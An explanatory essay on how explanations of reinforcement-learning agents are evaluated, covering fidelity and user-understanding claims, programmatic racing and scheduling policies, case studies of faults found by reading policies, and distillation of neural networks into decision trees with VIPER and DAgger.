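# How explanations of reinforcement-learning agents are evaluated, and what each evaluation can establish

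## Agents, explanations and the claims an evaluation can support

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Such agents have beaten professionals at poker and outplayed people at Go and chess, and they are also trained to control robots. Most of the strong ones store what they have learned in a neural network, and nobody can tell why an agent acts as it does by reading the network's parameters. Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) tries to make these agents understandable to people. The field grew quickly after 2017, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a programme on explainable AI. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers. Most of them propose a way of explaining agents and offer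 some evidence that it works, but what the evidence can establish depends on whether it is a printed decision tree with commentary, a computed score, or an experiment with volunteers.

Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, argues that a high reward is not enough because the training reward can leave out negative consequences that appear only after deployment and are hard or impossible to express mathematically. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this gap incompleteness and attribute the need for explanations to it. They see no need for explanations when mistakes have minor consequences or when long use has already validated a system, as with machines that sort letters by postal code.

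### A robot in a corridor

A robot moves along a corridor of four squares, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. It starts on square 2 and moves one square left or right per turn. Reaching square 1 earns 4 points, reaching square 4 earns 10, and either one ends the run. No other move earns anything. In reinforcement learning, the robot's square is the state, a move is an action, the points are rewards, and one run is an episode. The robot's policy is the rule by which it picks a move on each square.

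Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the next move, r₁ is the reward for the move after that, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, going right from square 2 earns nothing on the first move and 10 points on the second, so the return is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Going left earns 4 points at once, so the return is 4. These returns are Q-values. The Q-value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. On square 3, going right has a Q-value of 10, and going left has a Q-value of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 because the robot would have to turn round and arrive two moves later.

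The best policy takes the action with the highest Q-value in every state, which here means always going right. If γ drops to 0.3, going right from square 2 is worth 3 and going left is worth 4, so the best first move becomes left. An explanation that mentioned only the size of the two prizes would not account for this change.

Two decisions do not require a neural network, but a video game has far too many states to list, so a network estimates the Q-values or outputs the actions directly, and the policy exists only as the network's parameters. Suppose the corridor robot runs on such a network, which also receives as input the state of a lamp over square 4, and that the lamp was lit throughout training. One network might learn to go right whether or not the lamp is lit, while another might learn to go right when it is lit and left when it is dark. Both earn a return of 9 in every training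 episode, so we cannot tell them apart by their training returns. If the bulb fails after deployment, the second network will send the robot the wrong way.

### Policies people can read, and explanations added afterwards

An intrinsic explanation is a policy that people can read directly. "If the lamp is lit, go right; otherwise go left" is a complete policy for the corridor. It is a decision tree with a single test, and a reader can see the problem at once. Researchers also write policies as short programs, logical rules and equations. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run on an agent after training. For the robot, it could be a saliency map, which is a copy of the camera image that highlights the regions that most influenced the action. It could also be a counterfactual, such as "if the lamp had been dark, the robot would have gone left." In *A Survey on Interpretable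 Reinforcement Learning*, Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2024) use "interpretability" for the intrinsic property and "explainability" for the post-hoc operation, but many authors use the words interchangeably.

Surveys disagree about how to classify decision trees copied from neural networks. VIPER, a method from 2018, trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network that has already learned the task. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists it among the self-explainable methods. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) classifies it as post-hoc conversion, and Saulières groups it with surrogate models, which stand in for an opaque policy. Asking whether the tree or the network will control the robot resolves the disagreement. If the tree will, it is the policy, and any quirks it has will affect the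 robot's behaviour. If the network stays in control, the tree only describes it, and as Milani and colleagues point out, people are then reading an approximation of the original policy. The same tree therefore needs different evidence in the two cases.

Explanations also differ in how much of the agent they cover. "Right is worth 9 and left is worth 4" is a local explanation, since it explains one action in one state. The whole tree is a global explanation, since it gives the robot's action in every state. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorted 13 methods by whether they are local or global and whether they are intrinsic or post-hoc, and found examples of every combination. They classed as both intrinsic and local a Minecraft agent whose policy breaks a task into steps with human-readable names such as "get blue". In Saulières's much larger collection, 176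 works explain a policy, 90 explain single actions, and only 13 explain a particular sequence of actions.

The scope of explanation someone needs depends on their task. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that a person who must justify one decision needs a local explanation, while a person looking for bias needs a global one. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, note that agents commonly take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so a researcher relying on local explanations would have to go through hundreds of them and might still not see what the agent was doing overall. Results from experiments on explanations of single actions therefore don't automatically apply to the agent's whole policy.

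### Four claims

A paper that calls an agent explainable may be claiming any of four things, and it helps to give them names.

The simplest claim an evaluation can support is about the policy, for example that it earns a certain return, fits into a decision tree with seven tests, or never enters a dangerous state. An evaluator can compute or prove such claims without human participants.

A claim of fidelity is a claim that the explanation matches what the agent does or computes. "The robot goes right because it has learned that the larger prize is there" sounds plausible for either of the two networks, but it omits that one of them depends on the lamp. The evaluator can test for that dependence by switching the lamp off and watching the robot, which doesn't require a human audience either.

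A claim about understanding is a claim about a person. It is true if someone who has seen the explanation knows more about the agent than someone who has not. Researchers might test this by asking volunteers to predict where the robot will go when the lamp is dark. The comparison with people who saw no explanation matters because "right" is an easy guess in this corridor.

Finally, to claim that an explanation is useful is to claim that a person does some task better with it. For example, an engineer might find the lamp fault before the robot ships, or a co-worker might know when to override the robot.

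No claim on this list guarantees another. A printout of all the network's parameters has perfect fidelity but teaches a reader nothing. An explanation can also read well without being faithful, which is more worrying. Milani and colleagues discuss systems from 2018 and 2019 that learn to produce explanations from examples of people explaining actions in their own words. The output reads well, but it reflects how humans reason about the task, and nothing ties it to how the agent picked the action. Milani and colleagues warn that it may raise trust without any foundation. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for computed scores, warns that human judges tend to favour simple explanations, so relying heavily on their judgement can reward persuasiveness.

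Tests of understanding and tests of usefulness can also give different results, as a small grid world from Gyevnar and Towers shows. Skeletons attack, farmers grow crops, and a trained agent controls a soldier who protects them. In one kind of test, a participant looks at a scene and picks the soldier's next action from a list. In another, the participant controls a farmer and gets an explanation, such as that the soldier is about to cross a bridge because a skeleton is coming from the south. This test measures the team's score at the end of the episode. A participant could predict the soldier well but be too slow to use the explanation. Another could score well while ignoring it, since people can complete scoring tasks without an explanation, which Gyevnar and Towers list as the drawback of these tasks. A high score therefore supports a claim of usefulness only when compared with the score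 of a group that played without explanations.

### With real users, with volunteers, without people

Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote about machine learning in general, but XRL surveys still borrow their division of evaluations into three levels.

In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task with the explanations. If the explanations are meant to help doctors diagnose patients, the experimenter has doctors use them to diagnose patients and checks whether they catch more errors. If the full task takes too long, the experimenter can use a partial version. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe an important baseline, which is how well explanations written by humans help other people do the same task, and this would be one of the most informative measurements for an XRL method.

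Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people and simplifies the task, so that lay volunteers can take part at lower cost. Doshi-Velez and Kim sketch several designs:

- Participants see two explanations and choose the better one.
- Participants see an explanation and an input and must predict the output, whether or not that output is a good one. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this forward simulation, and it is close to what Zachary Lipton calls simulatability.
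- Participants see an explanation, an input and an output and must say what would have to change for the output to become a different one.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. It measures the quality of an explanation by a formal proxy, such as the number of features a model uses. This is cheap and repeatable, but it relies on earlier human experiments. Doshi-Velez and Kim give two examples, improving the accuracy of a model class already considered interpretable and making models sparser, and note that each assumes someone has run human experiments to validate the model class or the measure. For decision-tree policies, having fewer nodes is evidence that a tree is easier for readers only if an earlier experiment showed that readers cope better with fewer nodes, preferably on trees of similar size and kind.

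The levels correspond only loosely to the four claims. Application-grounded tests provide evidence about usefulness, and forward simulation provides evidence about understanding. But asking people to choose the better of two explanations is also a human-grounded test, and it shows only which one they prefer. Scores computed without people also support different kinds of claim. Tree size is a guess at how easily readers will understand the tree, whereas a fidelity score measures how well the explanation matches the agent, which can be established without readers. Doshi-Velez and Kim advise matching the type of evaluation to the claim, just as a paper on reliability should not report only accuracy.

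### Six measures and how often researchers use them

Qing and colleagues sort the evaluations in the XRL literature into six measures. The right-hand column relates each one to the four claims.

| Measure | What the evaluator does | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| User prediction | Asks people what the agent will do and scores the answers against its real choices, or tests their knowledge with a questionnaire | Understanding |
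| User confidence | Collects ratings of confidence and trust, or tracks how far people rely on the explanation | A statement about people's attitudes |
| Descriptiveness | Presents an example explanation and interprets it, as in a case study | That at least one example makes sense to its authors |
| Decision performance | Adds up the reward the agent collects | A claim about the policy |
| Fidelity | For a readable policy, measures how far it departs from the opaque one; for a post-hoc explanation, changes the actions in the states it marks as significant and records the change in return | Fidelity |
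| Robustness | Disturbs the input or the model's parameters and checks whether the explanation stays the same | Stability of the explanation |

Robustness is the easiest of these to read too much into. A procedure that printed the same sentence for every agent would be perfectly stable, but a faithful explanation should change when a network's parameters are scrambled enough to change its behaviour.

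Researchers use the labels "subjective" and "objective" differently. Qing and colleagues call the top three measures in the table subjective because they rely on human feedback (only informally, in the case of description), and they call the bottom three objective. Gyevnar and Towers instead use "subjective" for measures of what people report, such as a trust rating, and "objective" for measures of what people do, such as a score for correct predictions. Their distinction is more useful for telling whether people understand or only feel that they do.

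Qing and colleagues record which measures were used to evaluate each method. They list 21 self-explainable methods, those with readable policies, published between 2011 and 2022. Of these, 18 were evaluated only on decision performance and descriptiveness, meaning that their developers showed that the agent plays well, printed a tree or a program, and explained it to the reader. The other three each add one measure: user prediction for Trivedi and colleagues' method for learning programs (2021), robustness for VIPER, and fidelity for a 2019 policy-summarisation method, apparently the one by Topin and Veloso.

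Evaluations go beyond performance and description for 7 of the 13 methods that generate explanations by a separate reasoning procedure, and 4 of those 7 involve users. They also do so for 14 of the 31 methods that explain which states or features mattered. Both groups are tested more thoroughly than readable policies, but all 11 methods that explain an agent through its rewards are evaluated only through performance and description.

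These counts depend on how the surveyors coded each paper, and the coding is not always right. Qing and colleagues' later table lists only performance and description for linear model U-trees, a 2018 method that copies a network's Q-values into a tree. Puiutta and Veith say the same paper also measured fidelity, comparing the method with five other tree methods. They also say a 2019 paper on reward decomposition evaluated users' satisfaction or the method's utility, which Qing and colleagues' table does not show. The correct counts are therefore probably 17 rather than 18 and 10 rather than 11, so the imbalance remains.

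Qing and colleagues criticize the case studies for lacking numbers. They recommend fidelity and robustness scores for self-explainable methods, and tests with people mainly for generated explanations. This recommendation is only partly convincing. When the tree itself controls the robot, it matches the agent by definition, and a fidelity score only measures how closely it resembles a network that is no longer in use. Whether people can read the tree is still an open question, and it needs to be tested with people.

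Most surveyed XRL papers did not run a user study. Puiutta and Veith found in 2020 that 5 of their 13 selected methods had been evaluated for user satisfaction or utility. In 2022, Milani and colleagues counted user studies in 12 of 49 papers (24 per cent). The most recent large count, which Saulières published in October 2026 and which covers papers up to 2024, found them in 55 of 238 (23 per cent). The share has hardly changed, but the last two figures are not independent, because Saulières started from the papers in 12 earlier surveys, one of them by Milani and colleagues.

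A quarter is high compared with explainable AI as a whole. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found some form of human evaluation in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7 per cent. *Position* (2026), a survey of explainability research, found user studies in 11 per cent of papers and claims to have evaluated faithfulness, another word for fidelity, in 56 per cent. The methods differ too much to rank these figures. The 0.7 per cent comes from a keyword search, and the 11 per cent excludes human-computer interaction venues, where user studies are more common.

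Saulières thinks every XRL method should have at least a user study. That seems too strong for a decision tree whose developers claim only that it is easier to verify, since they could settle that claim with a proof instead. The requirement seems right for any claim about people's understanding, but even a quarter overstates how many papers have the evidence for such a claim, because a user study may consist entirely of ratings. Milani and colleagues object that some studies establish only whether people believe an explanation is useful. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) reports that few papers ask participants questions with a right answer, though the number is growing.

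## Case studies of readable policies

In a typical case study of a readable policy, the developers report its return next to a neural network's, print one example and explain it in a paragraph or two. Anyone with the code can repeat the measurement of return. The explanation is harder to assess because the people who wrote it also built the method, picked the example and know the task well.

A 2018 case study about a racing car reports much more than most case studies do, and other researchers have since repeated part of it.

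### The racing program

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, set out to learn a program that drives a car in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. The program receives recent readings from 29 sensors and sets the steering and acceleration.

Searching directly for a program with a high return works badly, because a small edit to a program can change its return drastically. The method therefore first trains a neural network to drive and then searches for a program that imitates it. The search tries programs with a similar structure to the current one, tunes their numerical parameters, and keeps the program whose outputs are closest to the network's. The new program then drives a lap, and the network supplies the action it would have taken in each situation along the way. These actions guide the search in situations that arise only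 from the program's own mistakes. The steps repeat until the return stops improving.

They also fixed the general form of the programs in advance. Each one consists of PID controllers, a standard engineering tool for holding a quantity near a target, and "if" statements that switch between them. Here is the acceleration program they print, which they learned on a track called Aalborg, in simplified notation:

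```
if -0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001:   target = 0.44
otherwise:                      target = 0.40

acceleration =  3.97 × (target - RPM now)
             +  0.01 × (sum of target - RPM over the last five readings)
             + 48.79 × (RPM one reading ago - RPM now)
```

TrackPos is the car's position relative to the track's centre line, so the first line checks whether the car is almost exactly in the middle. RPM is the engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1. The program aims for an engine speed of 0.44 in the middle of the track and 0.40 everywhere else.

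The formula then sets the acceleration. Its first term grows with the gap between the target and the current engine speed. The second adds a little more if the gap has persisted. The third reduces the acceleration when the engine is already speeding up. Suppose the engine has been running steadily at 0.42. In the middle of the track, the output is 3.97 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.08, so the car accelerates gently. Off the centre line, the output is −0.08, so the car eases off.

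The program uses only 2 of the 29 sensors. A reader can see that it holds a moderate engine speed, slightly higher on the centre line. A reader can also see that it doesn't use any information about the road ahead, so the target engine speed doesn't drop for a bend until the car has left the centre line.

### How the program drove

Verma and colleagues learned programs on two tracks and compared them with the networks.

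| | CG-Speedway-1, network | CG-Speedway-1, program | Aalborg, network | Aalborg, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lap time | 0:54.27 | 1:01.56 | 1:49.66 | 2:38.87 |
| Standard deviation of steering actions | 0.598 | 0.131 | 0.901 | 0.248 |
| Distance before crashing, sensors blocked with 50% probability | 21 m | 1,976 m | 71 m | 1,477 m |
| Distance before crashing, sensors blocked with 90% probability | 17 m | 200 m | 20 m | 287 m |

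The programs were 13 per cent slower than the networks on the easier track and 45 per cent slower on Aalborg, but they steered much more smoothly. For the blocked-sensor test, the experimenters made the RPM and TrackPos sensors return empty readings at random. They chose these two because the programs depend on them, which makes it more impressive that the programs drove much further than the networks.

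Each policy was also tested on two tracks not used in its training. The programs finished all four of these transfer tracks, while the networks crashed on every one after between 1.6 and 3.2 kilometres.

Finally, they proved two properties of the acceleration program. If the last few engine-speed readings differ by less than 0.006 in total, the acceleration changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. And for any RPM between 0 and 1 and any TrackPos between −1 and 1, the acceleration stays between −54.53 and 53.03. Nearly all of that range comes from the damping term, which has a weight of 48.79. They concede that these bounds are not very useful in TORCS, since the simulator clips the actions anyway, but they do demonstrate that a short program allows proofs about every possible input. As far as they knew in 2018, no verification tool could handle their network, which had three layers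 of 600 units, in a reasonable time. The developers of VIPER showed that year that decision trees also allow such proofs.

All of these results are about the policy. They would be just as true if nobody could read the program.

### Does the branch matter?

On CG-Speedway-1, the program's "if" statement made no clear difference to lap time, although the obvious summary of the program, that the car speeds up when it is centred and eases off when it drifts, makes that statement central. Verma and colleagues also learned programs without "if" statements. On this track, the version without branches took 1:01.60 per lap and the version with a branch took 1:01.56, and they note that a difference of less than a second can come from the car's starting position. On Aalborg, the version without branches was about six seconds slower than the version with a branch, at 2:45.13.

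The tie is odd, because the algorithm is supposed to choose the program with fewer "if" statements whenever two lap times are within a second of each other. It should therefore have chosen the branchless program on CG-Speedway-1. That program came from a separate run, so perhaps the algorithm never compared the two.

It is hard to tell how much the branch matters by reading it. In the Aalborg program, switching targets changes the acceleration by 3.97 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 5 × 0.04 = 0.16. The damping term changes it by the same amount when the engine speed changes by only 0.003 between two readings. The program for CG-Speedway-1, printed in an appendix, looks almost identical, with the same structure and targets (0.64 and 0.60) that are also 0.04 apart. But its weight on the five-reading sum is 5.02 instead of 0.01, so switching targets changes the acceleration by 1.04, more than six times as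 much.

The branch therefore has the larger effect on the track where removing it does not worsen performance. One possible reason is that the condition is ten times narrower there (TrackPos must be within 0.0001 of the centre), so the car may rarely meet it. Verma and colleagues don't report how often it does. If so, "it speeds up when centred" correctly describes the code but is almost irrelevant to how the car drives.

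We can tell what a line of a program does by reading it, but we have to run the program without it to find out how much it contributes. An easy test of the branch would be to set both targets in the printed program to the same number and drive the lap again. Comparing the versions with and without branches is less informative, since their other constants may differ too.

### Do programs cope better with new situations?

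Later work has taken up the transfer results more than the reading of the program. Several later papers also reported that programs generalise better than neural networks to situations outside their training. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the racing programs transferred better simply because they drive slowly, which makes unfamiliar bends easier to get round.

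To test this, they changed the reward for the network. The original reward at each moment is

reward = β × V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|

where V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, d is the distance from the centre line, and β is 1. The first term rewards progress along the track, and the other two penalise moving sideways and being off-centre. Rajabpour and colleagues reduced β to 0.5, which makes speed less valuable compared with staying in the middle.

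| New track | Program (2018) | Network, original reward (2018) | Network, cautious reward (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG track 2 | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48, finished by 10 of 13 networks |
| E-Road | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54, finished by 9 of 13 |
| Alpine 2 | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13, finished by 4 of 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46, finished by 4 of 4 |

The denominators include only the networks that learned to finish the track they trained on, which were 13 of the 30 trained on CG-Speedway-1 and 4 of the 15 trained on Aalborg. The cautious reward therefore doesn't make training reliable, and four networks are not many. Still, they are enough to show that a network can transfer to these tracks. Slow driving can't fully explain the transfer, because the cautious networks were faster than the program on Aalborg (2:24 against 2:38) and much faster on Ruudskogen.

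The 2018 numbers have a similar weakness because they come from only three models. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a follow-up by Verma and other co-authors, reports median lap times and crash rates over 25 random seeds, meaning 25 training runs that differ only in their random choices. These 25 runs are a much better basis for comparison, especially since TORCS can behave differently even with the same seed.

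Rajabpour and colleagues found a different cause in Karel, a grid world where an agent walks around and moves markers. Programs in the Karel language can check only a few simple conditions, such as whether the square in front is clear. In earlier work from 2021, the programs outperformed a network that saw the entire grid. That network scored at most 0.01 out of 1 on each of five tasks when moved from small grids to a 100 by 100 grid. Rajabpour and colleagues instead trained a simple network on the same kind of sparse information as the programs, along with the agent's previous action. It scored a perfect 1.00 on four of the five tasks, on both the small grids and the large one. The programs did so on only two, and on a third their score fell from 0.81 on the small grids to 0.21 on the large one. On the remaining task, harvesting, every method failed on the large grid.

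The 2018 measurements remain valid, since that program finished the tracks and those networks crashed. But on these benchmarks, the program's advantage seems to come from its inputs and reward, and a network can have the same advantage. Rajabpour and colleagues still think programs have a real advantage, and suggest testing for it with tasks that need structured memory, such as a stack, which is hard for neural networks to learn.

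### Readable by construction

Verma and colleagues did not test readability experimentally because, they write, interpretability "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments". They say instead that their policies are compact and readable by construction, and give the acceleration program as an example. By their account, their programming language and its restrictions express what they consider interpretable. The study therefore assumes that its policies are interpretable, and none of its results could have counted against that assumption.

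Experiments do take time and money, but a suitable design already existed. Doshi-Velez and Kim had described forward simulation a year earlier, which here would mean showing people the program and some sensor readings and asking them whether the car will speed up. Researchers have since run experiments of this type on trees and programs. Even so, Qing and colleagues report that many papers in the field treat explainability as a subjective perception that is not worth focusing on.

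Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, object to the common practice of presenting specific programs and claiming that they are interpretable, and cite the racing paper as an example. They suspect that proper studies are rare because such studies would need human programmers. Their main argument is that a policy isn't necessarily interpretable because it is a program. In a language with commands for adding layers and nodes, one can write a neural network as a program that nobody would call readable.

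The racing program's language rules this out, but the claim then depends on the choice of language, and someone has to show that people can read programs in it. Bashir and colleagues propose a score computed by language models as a cheap substitute for user studies, which they maintain should remain the gold standard.

A more recent example shows what can go wrong when only the authors read a policy. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) presents a decision tree that controls a tiger chasing a randomly moving antelope on a five-by-five grid. The tree takes four numbers as input, the horizontal and vertical positions of both animals, scaled to between 0 and 1. It makes at most three tests before choosing a move, so eight rules cover all 625 states.

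Xiong and colleagues find three strategies in the tree, which they call cornering, pursuit and escape prevention. They say that in pursuit, the tiger moves up when it is below the antelope and down when it is above. But the tests they quote for this compare the tiger's vertical position only with 0.4, not with the antelope's position. If the tiger is on the second row from the bottom and the antelope is on the bottom row, away from the left wall, then under the rules as they describe them, the tiger moves up, away from the antelope.

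The rule makes some sense, since an antelope is more likely to be above a tiger that is low on the grid. But "pursuit" describes what a sensible tiger would do, and the tree follows a cruder rule that often has the same result. The paper also says the tree is simulatable because it is small, which is true in the narrow sense that anyone can follow three tests by hand. Yet its summary shows that people can misdescribe such a tree even with it in front of them.

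### Faults found by reading

Defenders of case studies can fairly reply that reading a policy sometimes reveals a fault that others can check.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, build agents that make decisions through named concepts, such as the positions of objects and the relations between them. In Pong, the video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth, they found an agent that relied on the position of the opponent's paddle. The opponent normally follows the ball, so its paddle is a good clue to where the ball is, but the clue becomes worthless when the opponent behaves differently. Delfosse and colleagues were able to correct the problem, which they describe as previously unknown even though researchers had trained agents on Pong for years.

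Anyone can check this finding by freezing or hiding the opponent's paddle and seeing whether the agent starts to miss. The check doesn't depend on a judgement about what is readable.

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) contains a similar case. It introduces SYMPOL, a method that trains a decision tree directly by reinforcement learning instead of copying a neural network. The agent has to reach a goal on a grid without stepping into lava. According to *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), which describes the same study, the goal was always in the top right corner during training and the lava never moved. From the tree, the developers concluded that the agent's behaviour depended on this layout. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns useful skills in training but pursues an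 unintended goal. The developers then moved the goal and the lava, and the agent got stuck. They later retrained it with random positions.

This is much better evidence than the names of the tiger's strategies, because the developers used the tree to make a prediction and then ran a test that could have proved it wrong. The tree was also the policy itself, which matters because the developers found that trees copied from networks often lose a lot of information.

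The SYMPOL study shows that reading a policy can reveal such a fault, but not that it does so sooner or more often than ordinary testing. The developers used an environment designed to provoke this failure, so they knew what to look for. Someone with an opaque network could also have moved the goal and watched the agent get stuck. The Pong case is stronger in this respect because nobody had set up the problem in advance. In both cases, however, the people who read the policy had also developed the method.

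### Two papers from May 2026

The usual procedure has changed little since 2018. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, learn programs for job shop scheduling, where a factory has to process many jobs on several machines and finish as early as possible. Each job is a sequence of operations with a fixed order. Their programs choose between established rules of thumb, depending on five measures of the current situation. They print this one:

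```
if 1.00 + 0.79 LD - 0.84 AM + 1.20 AO - 0.84 JD - 1.84 ST > 0:
    take the job with the most work remaining
else if -1.11 - 0.24 LD + 1.66 AM + 1.35 AO - 1.98 JD + 1.46 ST > 0:
    take the job with the fewest operations remaining
else:
    take the job with the shortest next operation
```

AM and AO are the shares of machines and operations that are available. LD, JD and ST stand for "machine load balance", "job remaining time balance" and "shortest operation remaining time balance". On one set of benchmark problems with 15 jobs and 15 machines, the method's schedules were 9.1 per cent longer than the best known ones, compared with 17.0 per cent for a neural network that chose between the same rules.

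Hu and colleagues interpret the first condition as a rule to choose the job with the most work when many operations are available and their durations are similar. They also gave the program to ChatGPT-4.1, which wrote that this rule applies when many operations are available and "resources are balanced". This gets the effect of machine balance backwards. LD is the difference between the highest and lowest machine load, divided by the highest, so it is 0 when the loads are equal and rises as they become less equal. Its coefficient is positive, so unbalanced loads make the rule more likely to apply. A person who relies on the name "machine load balance" could easily make the same mistake.

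The paper also says that users can see the importance of each measure directly from the program. This works only if the measures vary about equally. ST, which compares the longest waiting operation with the shortest, has the largest coefficient in the first condition. But in a factory where some operations are always very long and others very short, ST would stay close to 1 and act almost like a constant. The paper describes studies with human subjects as valuable future work.

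The same three researchers published a second paper that month. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, train programs with the gradient-based methods normally used for neural networks, while gradually pushing the program towards a single definite structure. Their printed example is for CartPole, a classic task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright by moving left and right:

```
if -0.16 - 0.31 x - 2.1 v - 6.6 a - 2.3 w > 0:  push left
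else:  push right
```

Here x and v are the position and velocity of the cart, and a and w are the angle and angular velocity of the pole. Positive values point to the right. This one-line policy gets the maximum score of 500.

Anyone with a calculator can work out the action, and part of the rule is intuitive. A pole leaning right counts in favour of pushing right, which moves the cart back under it. But the rule gives v the same sign as a, so a cart already rolling right also counts in favour of pushing right. This is sound control, though it looks like a mistake, because the push tips the pole to the left and the cart can then roll left to follow it. A person could predict every action of this policy without knowing why the v term is there, so even perfect simulatability would leave part of the policy unexplained.

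Hu and colleagues consider it important to verify whether such programs really improve interpretability, but leave this to future work as well. They also warn that people may trust a policy too much because its syntax is readable, even when nobody has validated its behaviour.

### What one printed policy can support

A single example can establish some claims. The CartPole program shows that one weighted sum is enough to balance the pole. In 2018, the best CartPole program that Verma and colleagues found averaged 183 points out of 200, below the 195 that counts as solving the task. A single example can also establish a fault. If a printed policy depends on the opponent's paddle, that policy has the fault, regardless of the method's other outputs.

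A printed policy doesn't show that a method typically produces readable policies, because researchers choose which policies to print. The CartPole program printed in the *DiPRL* paper has one test, but the final programs from the three CartPole runs had an average depth of 4.67, and in this language each extra level of depth adds another test. The short program may be a simplified version or may come from another run. Either way, readers who take it as typical will expect simpler programs than the method usually produced. In the scheduling study, Hu and colleagues trained a separate program for every problem and every random seed, across eight collections of benchmark problems, and printed one of them.

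Much of the readability also comes from choices people make before any learning starts. The racing program is short partly because the simulator provides the car's position on the track as a single number, and because Verma and colleagues had already decided to build the program from PID controllers. The scheduling program relies on five measures and five rules of thumb that experts designed. Verma and colleagues note that they only considered environments with symbolic inputs, and that raw perception may raise further problems. A case study with such inputs doesn't show that the method would produce anything readable from camera images, because someone would first have to extract the car's position from them.

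A case study also can't show that other people understand the policy. The researchers who write it know what a PID controller is, what the sensors measure and what they hoped the agent would learn. Even with that knowledge, Xiong and colleagues described a comparison between tiger and antelope that their tree doesn't make. A factory planner seeing the scheduling program for the first time would have less knowledge to help interpret it.

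The selection problem would be easy to fix. Authors could decide in advance to print the program from the first random seed, or the one of median length, and report the sizes of all the others. Testing whether people understand a policy is harder, because it requires readers who had no part in making it.

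## Trees copied from neural networks: agreement, return and proof

Many readable policies begin as copies of neural networks, made through a process called distillation. Verma and colleagues found their racing program by imitating a network, and other researchers produce decision trees in a similar way. Evaluators can also compare a distilled policy with the original network. But a tree can match most of the network's actions and still fail at the task, or match few of them and score higher than the network.

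### Making the copy

The simplest way to distil a network into a tree is to run the network, record each state it visits and the action it takes there, and then fit a tree that predicts the action from the state. The usual algorithm is CART, which builds the tree from the top down and at each node picks the test that best separates the actions.

Trees made this way often go wrong once they act on their own, because a network that drives well rarely leaves the road, so its records contain little about how to get back onto it. As with the racing program, the remedy is to let the tree act, then label the states it reaches with the actions the network would have taken. DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, adds these labelled states to the earlier data, fits a new tree to all the data and repeats the process.

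Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, found that DAgger produces much larger trees than necessary. It treats all mistakes as equally bad, so it spends many tests on states where the choice of action hardly matters. Their own method, VIPER, keeps the cycle but fits each tree to a weighted sample of the data, in which states appear in proportion to

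weight(s) = V(s) − lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a

V(s) is the expected return from state s if the network chooses every action. The weight is therefore the expected return lost by taking the worst action in s and letting the network act from then on.

For the corridor robot with γ = 0.9, the weight of square 2 is 9 − 4 = 5, and that of square 3 is 10 − 8.1 = 1.9. If the robot visits both squares equally often, 72 per cent of the weighted sample will come from square 2. Giving square 2 more weight is sensible because a wrong move there ends the run with the small prize, while the robot can recover from a wrong move on square 3 by turning round.

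In the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the weighting made a large difference to the size of the tree needed to reach a given score:

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

These counts include the leaves, so a tree with 769 nodes has 384 tests.

Some networks output only action probabilities, not Q-values. For these, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability in place of its Q-value. The weight then depends on how low the probability of the least likely action is. This is a less direct guide to how much a wrong action would reduce the return, because a network can give one action nearly all the probability even when the choice matters little.

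Later methods are also designed to account for how bad each mistake is. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) fits simple copies, such as linear policies, using an imitation method based on the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. But most distillation techniques still aim only to match the original's behaviour as closely as possible, according to *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026).

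### Three ways to compare a copy with its original

An evaluator can compare a tree with its network in at least three ways:

- **Matching actions.** Take a set of states, usually ones the network visited, and count the share in which the tree and the network choose the same action. This is what most papers mean by fidelity.
- **Loss in return.** Run both policies and subtract the tree's return from the network's.
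- **Agreement on the tree's own states.** Let the tree act and count how often the network would have done the same. A tree that matches the network well on the road may match it badly in the ditch, and only this comparison includes the ditch.

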